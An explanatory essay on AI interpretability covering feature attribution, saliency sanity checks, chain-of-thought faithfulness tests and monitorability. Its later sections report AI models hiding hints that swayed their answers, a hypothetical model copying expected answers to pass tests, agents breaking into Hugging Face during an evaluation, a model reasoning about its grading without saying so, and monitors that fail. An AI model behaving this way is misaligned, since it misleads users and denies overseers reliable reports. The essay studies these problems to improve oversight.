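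### Searching for a different decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been £2,000 higher." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

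To find a counterfactual, the software searches for an input that is as close as possible to the original but gets the desired decision, which requires a measure of distance between inputs. Anyone who can run the model can check the result by entering the changed input, so a counterfactual is easier to verify than a Shapley value.

Someone still has to decide what counts as close. An extra £2,000 of income and one fewer late payment have no common unit, and a different way of scaling them may produce a different explanation. Several changes may work equally well, so an applicant who hears only about income may not learn that the lender had also recorded a debt by mistake. The smallest change may be useless, such as being three years younger. It may also be impossible to change one entry on the form without changing another, since someone who pays off a loan from savings reduces both the debt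 and the savings.

For photographs, the nearest input with a different answer may look identical to the original. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and Létoffé and colleagues point out that any set of changes that alters the answer is one. A radiologist might be told, accurately, that invisible changes to 400 pixels would have reversed a diagnosis. This shows that the model is fragile, but it does not help the radiologist judge that diagnosis.

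### Heat maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained. At each stage they made new heat maps for the same pictures and compared them with the originals. They tested a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

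Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map of regions. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed at any stage, so a developer could not use them to tell a trained network from a useless one.

The researchers also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which might look like a sensible explanation to someone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

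Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird", so people may accept the map because it matches the reason they would give.

Integrated gradients gives each pixel a score whose sign shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. The signed scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar to the originals, and a person could still make out the bird.

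Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which used only unsigned scores. Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit picture are black. With a black baseline, those pixels get a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so any two maps agree on most of the picture. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly what random numbers multiplied by the same picture would produce. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0.

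This is a good defence of the numbers but a weaker one of the pictures people look at. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the display of heat maps needs more work, and say they are not trying to show that the methods are trustworthy.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the test itself. Maps score better on it the more they change, so a method that produced random noise would get an excellent score. They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, and the map should still show the lake as unimportant. Binder had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that also did poorly on the test. Both it and guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients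 when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring parts of a picture and measured the effect on the output.

Their argument about lower layers explains some similarity between maps, but not why a map would stay the same once every layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the choice of pictures was partly responsible. It used pictures containing more than one object and networks trained to respond to only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph of a bird has one obvious thing to outline, so a method can highlight it without revealing much about the network. Failing the test is therefore a reason for caution with that kind of picture, and passing it is only weak evidence that a map is faithful.

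### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

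The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.

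The methods sometimes agreed. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of only 0.001 when both scored individual pixels.

Two methods can disagree and both be right because they measure different things, as in the example of the smaller of two inputs. The disagreement becomes a problem when people have to choose one explanation and don't know which question they need it to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, mostly users of such methods. They often said they chose one because its method had a better theory or was newer (33%), because it matched their intuition (32%), or because its method suited tabular data (23%). Choosing the explanation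 that matches intuition favors plausibility and would tend to hide surprises like the one that revealed the snow behind the wolves.

Fourteen of these people had met disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Measuring faithfulness would be the best solution if researchers agreed on how to do it, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent. One records how far the output falls when the inputs with the highest scores are removed. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients passes this check by design, so passing provides no evidence about a particular explanation.

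Another possible response is to change the model, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare developers some confusion, and a model on which the methods agree may be simpler, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### The same method after retraining

Even a single method may give different reasons if the developer retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are usually closely correlated. If a lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start the training, SHAP may rank income above the debt ratio about half the time and below it the other half. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public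 datasets.

They also gave a Lean-checked proof that no method can avoid this completely. When two inputs carry much the same information, equally good models can rely mainly on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to another. A fixed ranking must either be wrong about some models or declare a tie.

They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models, after which fewer than 1% of the rankings reversed. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which facts help to predict default. It is less suitable for an applicant, because only one model made the decision, and an average over 25 may not describe it. If the lender's model relied on income, income is the correct answer, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on something else.

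### A proof about guessing

The lender's applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

To see why, suppose two models use only income. Both have an average score of 50 and give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 60. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income, the only input, gets +10 in both models. But around £30,000, the score may rise with income in one model and fall in the other, so you can't tell from the +10 alone whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

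Conversely, two models may give matching scores to anyone who earns around £30,000 but different scores to millionaires. Their average scores then differ, and so do their attributions for our applicant, even though a small change in the applicant's income would affect both models' scores equally.

The theorem covers every method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which scores inputs separately when they don't interact. It also assumes that the model could have a wide range of shapes, as neural networks can. For any rule that uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input, the worst-case chance of being right when it rises plus the worst-case chance of being right when it falls is at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

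The scores may still be informative about the models people actually train, since a worst case may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For individual inputs, they asked whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by running the networks on copies of the data with the input changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

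SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to chance on images. The image test was a hard one for heat maps, because the researchers asked about single pixels and people usually look at whole regions. The researchers report similar results for changes from 1% to 50% of the range, which weakens the possible defense that SHAP's values describe larger changes.

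The mistake they warn about occurs in published research. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the values, as in the example of the applicant's debt.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a specified sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than a known rate. That many runs is practical for a small model. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so nobody could test every combination of pixels in a photograph this way.

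Scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when some inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, and that scores for suitable groups can succeed. In the lender's example, a joint score for "this income with this debt" would have shown the interaction that the separate averages did not show.

### Attribution for language models

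Language models make attribution harder because both the question and the answer may be long. A user might want to know which sentence of a report led a model to generate a particular claim. The obvious test is to remove a sentence and see whether the claim disappears.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) used this test on biographies. Removing the chosen sentences had a limited effect for every method it compared, because a language model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. If someone deletes the sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model may state the fact anyway. An unchanged answer could mean that the method chose the wrong sentence, or that the model had used the sentence but could produce the same answer without it.

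Tests that only partly remove text can also be unfair, but for a different reason. They disturb each word to a degree that depends on its score, then measure the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher scores overall leaves more of the text intact, which can skew comparisons between methods. Its corrected test adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. The differences between methods were then more informative. Some picked out a small set of words that was enough to support the answer, some found evidence spread over much of the text, and others gave high scores to nearly everything.

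Madsen and colleagues propose a stricter definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated kind of change to within a stated margin, and the model's training must have included that kind of change. In their view, gradient methods fail the first requirement because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people want to know the effect of removing whole words. Methods that remove words usually fail the second because the model wasn't trained on text with such gaps and may respond oddly.

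Madsen and colleagues therefore train their models on text with hidden words, so that hiding a word later is a fair test. This seems the right approach for developers who can choose how to train a model, but it doesn't help with models that already exist. It also shows only what happens when a word is missing. To find out what the model would have written if the report had said "benign" instead of "malignant", a user has to change the word and run the model again.

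Researchers can also calculate attributions for a language model's internal features instead of its input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. When a simple linear classifier took the features as input, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same result. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but only −0.05 with the direction, which was not statistically different from zero. The classifier's weights had a higher correlation with direction, at 0.41. The SHAP scores could help researchers choose which features to test first, but not predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output.

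### Matching the method to the question

The table gives the question that each method answers and the one people often mistake it for.

| Method | Question it answers | Question people often mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which parts best account for the changes in the output when software hides random parts of this input? | What rule does the model follow in general? |
| SHAP | How far does each value move the expected output from the average, averaged over all orders? | What would happen if this input changed? |
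| Gradient | How much would a tiny change in each input alter the output? | How much did each input contribute to the answer? |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from a chosen baseline builds up through each input along a straight path? | Which inputs did the model need? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What small change to this input would produce a different decision? | What was the reason for the decision? |

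Running the model again with a smaller debt shows an applicant whether less debt would have helped. The answer is correct for that model even when the Shapley value of debt is 0, so the applicant does not need an attribution score for this question.

Attribution is more useful when nobody yet knows which change to try. A photograph may have millions of pixels, too many to try editing each one, but a heat map can suggest where to start, as it did with the tag in the horse pictures.

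## When a model writes out its reasoning, is that how it reached the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a pupil's working than a heat map does. If a problem takes more steps than the network can do before producing a token, the text can be part of how the model reaches its answer, because later steps depend on the earlier ones. On easier questions, the text may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. In both cases it can leave out something that changed the answer, so a reader can't treat it as a complete record.

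### Why written steps can be real working

In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. *Show Your Work*, their paper, reported that this helped the models add long numbers and predict what short programs would do. Other researchers soon found that a large model would write such steps without special training if the prompt contained a few worked examples. They called this text a chain of thought. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

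Written steps help because a network has a fixed number of layers and goes through them once per token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. A model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately has to do the whole multiplication in one pass. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", the network then runs on text that contains both results and only has to add them, so the written numbers are part of the calculation.

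Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured how much models depend on their written steps, using a puzzle with only one correct result at each step. The model has to track the letters A to D, which start in boxes 1 to 4, through as many as 24 swaps. There are 24 possible final arrangements, so guessing is right about 4% of the time. Twelve models from three families could track the letters reasonably well in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, no better than guessing. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, got nearly every problem right when it could write down the arrangement after each swap.

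Xin also replaced one written step with a false one and let the model continue. Suppose the letters start as A B C D and the first swap, of boxes 1 and 2, gives B A C D. Xin might change that line to C A B D. If the next swap is of boxes 2 and 4, the correct result is B D C A, but a model that relies on the altered line will get C D B A. The 14-billion-parameter models gave answers that followed from the false step 97–100% of the time. The smallest models in the same family did so only 16–18% of the time, mostly because they could not track the letters in the first place. Hardly any model went back to the correct arrangement.

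This is strong evidence that the text was part of the calculation. It doesn't show that the models reasoned well, since a careful pupil might have noticed that the altered line didn't follow from the one before. The prompt also told the models to write every arrangement in a set format, whereas a model that chooses what to write may leave out steps, particularly those it can do in a single pass. On problems with only two swaps, the best of these models was right 58% of the time without writing anything.

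### Reasons for an answer that was already settled

If a model can produce 408 in a single pass, it doesn't need the line about 17 × 20, and a mistake in that line may not change the answer. The steps may be correct arithmetic and still be a rationalisation, a justification that did not produce the answer. Xin cites a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them or added mistakes. On many tasks, the answers of larger models depended less on the text than those of smaller ones. The puzzle results seem to contradict this, probably because the puzzle could not be done without the steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of a mismatch between written reasoning and computation, by tracing examples such as 36 + 59 inside a network.

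A chain of thought can also be unfaithful in ways other than rationalisation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model may need the extra passes through the network it gets by writing more tokens, even though the words do not describe what happens in those passes. The exact wording might also carry information that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

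Researchers need different tests for these problems. To look for rationalisation, they can plant something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. To find out whether the content of the steps matters, they can alter or delete some, as Xin did. They can also reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from a set of tests, because no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

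### The planted-hint test

The best-known of these tests comes from a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Later versions mostly follow these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
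3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness score is

number of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / number of switched answers

Suppose the hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30. The score is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

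Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. An honest student would write that the note was one reason for the choice. Anthropic's researchers used several kinds of hint, including a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option, the answer placed in what looked like data attached to the question, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong.

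When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. In one example from Anthropic, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer and is given a hint that the answer is fish. It then writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

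Scores were lower on harder questions, which is discouraging because people most need to see the reasoning when they can't easily judge the answer. But the models could answer even these questions without written steps, unlike the box puzzle. Anthropic's researchers accept that models might reveal more of their reasoning on a task they couldn't do without writing it out.

They tried to raise the scores by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would rely more on its chain of thought. The scores rose at first, by about two-thirds on one set of questions and two-fifths on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Kirchner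 and colleagues found that rewarding a model for its final answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow.

### The same test on more models

Two models are a small sample. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 questions, with hints pointing to wrong answers, to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained very little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

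The kind of hint also made a large difference.

| What the prompt said about the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

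On these figures, a reader would be most likely to notice a hint that involved breaking rules and least likely to notice simple pressure to be consistent. That would be fairly reassuring for safety but less so for ordinary use, since people often tell a model what they or an expert already think. In Anthropic's results, however, DeepSeek R1 mentioned unauthorised hints less often than average. Young's version of that hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made a mention more likely.

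Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect whether the model mentions it. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A misleading hint conflicts with whatever else the model works out, which gives it something to discuss, while a helpful hint agrees with the rest and can easily go unmentioned.

### What reaches the final answer

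Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then an answer. Users may see only the answer, or the company's summary of the reasoning. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which the models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
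|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. It almost never appeared only in the answer. The hint appeared only in the reasoning 94.7% of the time for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

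The 11.8% in the last cell may be too low. Young's software searched for words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. A chain of thought is also much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain one of these words by accident. Even so, accidental matches are unlikely to explain differences as large as those between Step and Qwen.

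In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the chains of thought of three models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, which supports the view that written reasoning affects what comes next. A user who sees no reason in an answer might ask the model for one, so the researchers also asked the models to explain the changed answers. For the most extreme insertions, more than 90% of the explanations left out the inserted sentences and gave unrelated reasons.

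The model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so it is better evidence of how the model reached that answer than an explanation the user requests afterwards, though either may leave out something that influenced it.

### Does a missing hint mean unfaithful reasoning?

Real questions rarely come with planted hints such as a stolen answer key, and most of what people ask models to do is unlike a multiple-choice quiz. Anthropic's researchers mention both limits. However, a hint is a convenient stand-in for any fact that sways an answer, such as a patient's own guess about a diagnosis. Young also cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning in answers to questions without planted hints.

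A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily concealing it. If two options already looked about equally good, a professor's opinion might decide between them, and the model's reasons for the chosen option could be accurate but incomplete. Some answers might also have changed without the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and any small change to a prompt can alter an answer that the model was unsure about. If such an answer happened to change to the hinted option, the test would count the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

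The gap between the reasoning and the final answer may also have an innocent explanation. Young's prompt asked for exactly one option, and nobody would expect a reply of "C" to mention a professor. Young suggests that the gap comes from training rather than an intention to deceive, perhaps because developers reward correct answers without requiring them to report what influenced them. This is a hypothesis, but it needs fewer assumptions than deliberate concealment. Either way, the final answer doesn't tell the reader why the model chose C.

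A more serious problem is that the scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young scored the same 10,276 cases a second way, first searching for telltale phrases and then using a panel of three models to classify the unclear cases. The overall score rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the score for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving from seventh place to first among the 12 models.

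Most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A search for "the professor believes" accepts any mention, even if the model gives other reasons for its choice. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Both measures are reasonable, but only the second comes close to faithfulness, and it requires judging which reasons in a text really mattered. Different hints and judges probably also explain much of the difference between DeepSeek R1's scores of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's.

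Tests that alter the steps have a different weakness because they may measure ability. In Xin's experiment, how often a model followed a false step correlated at 0.99 with how accurately it tracked the letters. A model that can't follow the swaps can't follow them from a false starting point either. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the change. The smallest models still followed the false step only about 40% of the time and the largest almost always, so the test doesn't measure accuracy alone. But this correction requires knowing the right result at every step, and researchers rarely know that for ordinary questions.

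No single percentage measures how faithful a model's reasoning is. Comparisons between models are more informative if they use the same hints and the same judge, and every method tried so far has found that some influences go unmentioned. A mention of the professor is a sign that the professor may have affected the answer. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the professor had no effect, so it would be unwise to certify a model as free from a bias because the bias never appears in its reasoning.

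### People also misreport their reasons

Many people would reply that humans are no better. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked whether position could have affected their choice.

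Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, without special access to the real one. Observers who had only heard about a situation tended to suggest the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Hao and colleagues found something very similar when they asked models to explain their answers.

The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who would reject a model because its explanations are imperfect, but it is a weaker reason to rely on those explanations. People know that human self-reports are unreliable, so medical researchers don't tell patients which treatment they are getting, and banks have someone else check the accounts. People also understand what sways a colleague better than what sways a language model. A single model may answer the same kind of question for millions of people, so an influence missing from its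 explanations could skew all those answers in the same direction.

The shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, whereas a pupil doing long multiplication on paper needs the written digits to get the answer. If a teacher changed one of those digits halfway through, the result would probably change. The pupil's page is therefore better evidence of how the answer was reached than the shoppers' reasons are, much as the steps of the box puzzle are better evidence than a model's argument for fish.

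### Reasoning that a monitor can use

For some purposes, a chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete account. Suppose a model repairing software writes that it will make the tests pass by copying in the expected answers. Someone who reads this can stop the model, even if the sentence omits most of what happened in the network. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's output and reasoning can detect a given behaviour. The reader, or monitor, is often another AI model, because there is too much text for people to read.

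In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI says its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running. For the system to catch it, the written reasoning would have had to contain signs of the break-in, but not to be faithful in every respect.

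Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue from two case studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable, or the reverse. In one study, a model with 14 billion parameters looked for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They take this as some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation, though they don't claim to have shown that it was faithful.

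Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas grading everything "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. People had rated 34 analyses by this model and two larger ones as incorrect, and the jury gave that grade to only four of them.

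One analysis dealt with a C program that copies text. C marks the end of a text with a zero character, and the model claimed that extra zeros in the middle would make the program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this explanation, which sounded technical and coherent but was wrong. The functions that copy the text stop at the same zero as the function that measures it, so the copy fits. More faithful reasoning would not have helped the jury, because it could not see the mistake.

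The other case study used the professor hint. GPT-5.4, the monitor, correctly judged whether the hint had changed each of 22 answers. But the researchers tried seven times to find a specific place in the network that carried the hint's influence and failed each time. Nobody had established how the hint worked or whether the reasoning described it accurately.

Neither study quite tests the monitoring that companies do. Grading a security analysis requires technical knowledge, whereas many monitors only have to notice that a model is doing something forbidden. Li and colleagues report that the task with the professor hint was too easy because GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers. A simple rule that compared those answers with the model's did just as well without the reasoning. The studies still show that measuring one property can't replace measuring the other.

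They propose that anyone making a claim about a chain of thought should state which links they have tested: from the computation to the text, from the text to the answer, or from the text and answer to the monitor's verdict. In their example, a university uses the model from the second study as a tutor. The evidence would support using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a claim about an expert, at least in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

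### Monitorability in the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and a monitor then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a programming problem. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

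When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote long reasoning of about the same length. It remained in a few tests, including one that measured how a patient's opinion affected answers to health questions. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

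Astra did better than Sol in some respects. In the same health test, its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. Monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers were also generally better at judging Astra than Sol. But for both models, monitors did considerably better when they could read the chain of thought. A monitor often can't tell from actions alone whether a mistake was honest or deliberate.

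Astra may write out less reasoning partly because it needs less. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem takes people. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute had limited time for its tests and warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had unclear phrases more often, although people could generally still follow it.

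The other leading developers have reported related difficulties. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model often reasoned about how it would be graded and did not always put this into words. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. They also note that in Anthropic's own tests, unfaithful reasoning has become less common in more powerful models. These companies use different tests, so it is hard to say whose models are easiest to monitor or how fast this is changing.

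The decline in Astra's case is worrying because its likely cause is that models are becoming able to do more before producing a token, so fewer problems will force them to write out their steps. The best reason to believe that written steps are real working is that the model could not have reached the answer without them. The models in Xin's experiment had to write the arrangements down because they could not track four swaps in a single pass, but later models may not need to. Very long problems should still require written steps, so the reasoning could remain useful for these even if it becomes a poor guide to how models solve shorter ones.

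OpenAI decided to release Astra partly because its other tests found the model less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. If later models show similar declines, the company expects to soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its current monitoring systems' ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the change in future training and studying monitors that read a network's activations instead of its text.

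## Can the steps be read from inside the network?

Researchers can read some of the steps. For short, simple questions, they have traced the main calculations from a language model's input to its answer. They confirmed several of these by altering activations and seeing how the answer changed. But each trace leaves out much of what the network does and takes hours of skilled work. A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences with far less effort, but some of the sentences are false.

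### One sum from start to finish

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, can answer 36 + 59 without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced this computation and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, and the table shows the main features on each path.

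| What the feature responds to | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Adding something near 57 | Adding something that ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two results together are enough to give 95. The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but 95 is still the closest number to it that ends in 5.

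The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and most people also know from memory that 6 + 9 makes 15. But the network gets the 9 in 95 from the estimate, without carrying, whereas a pupil taught the school method adds 3, 5 and the carried 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same features as before. The reply was therefore plausible but largely unfaithful, because the model had added the 6 and the 9 but had not carried the 1.

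Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its errors, and nothing in ordinary training connects the two skills.

### How researchers find the paths

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The layers between them process the information at each token separately, using units, usually called neurons, like those in the two-switch network. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to find the steps by labeling each neuron.

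Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to stand in for the neurons. It takes the same inputs as the neuron layers and learns to produce the same outputs, but it does so with features. Training minimises

error in reproducing the neuron layers' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only something like a hundred of them are active at any one token, few enough for a person to look at each.

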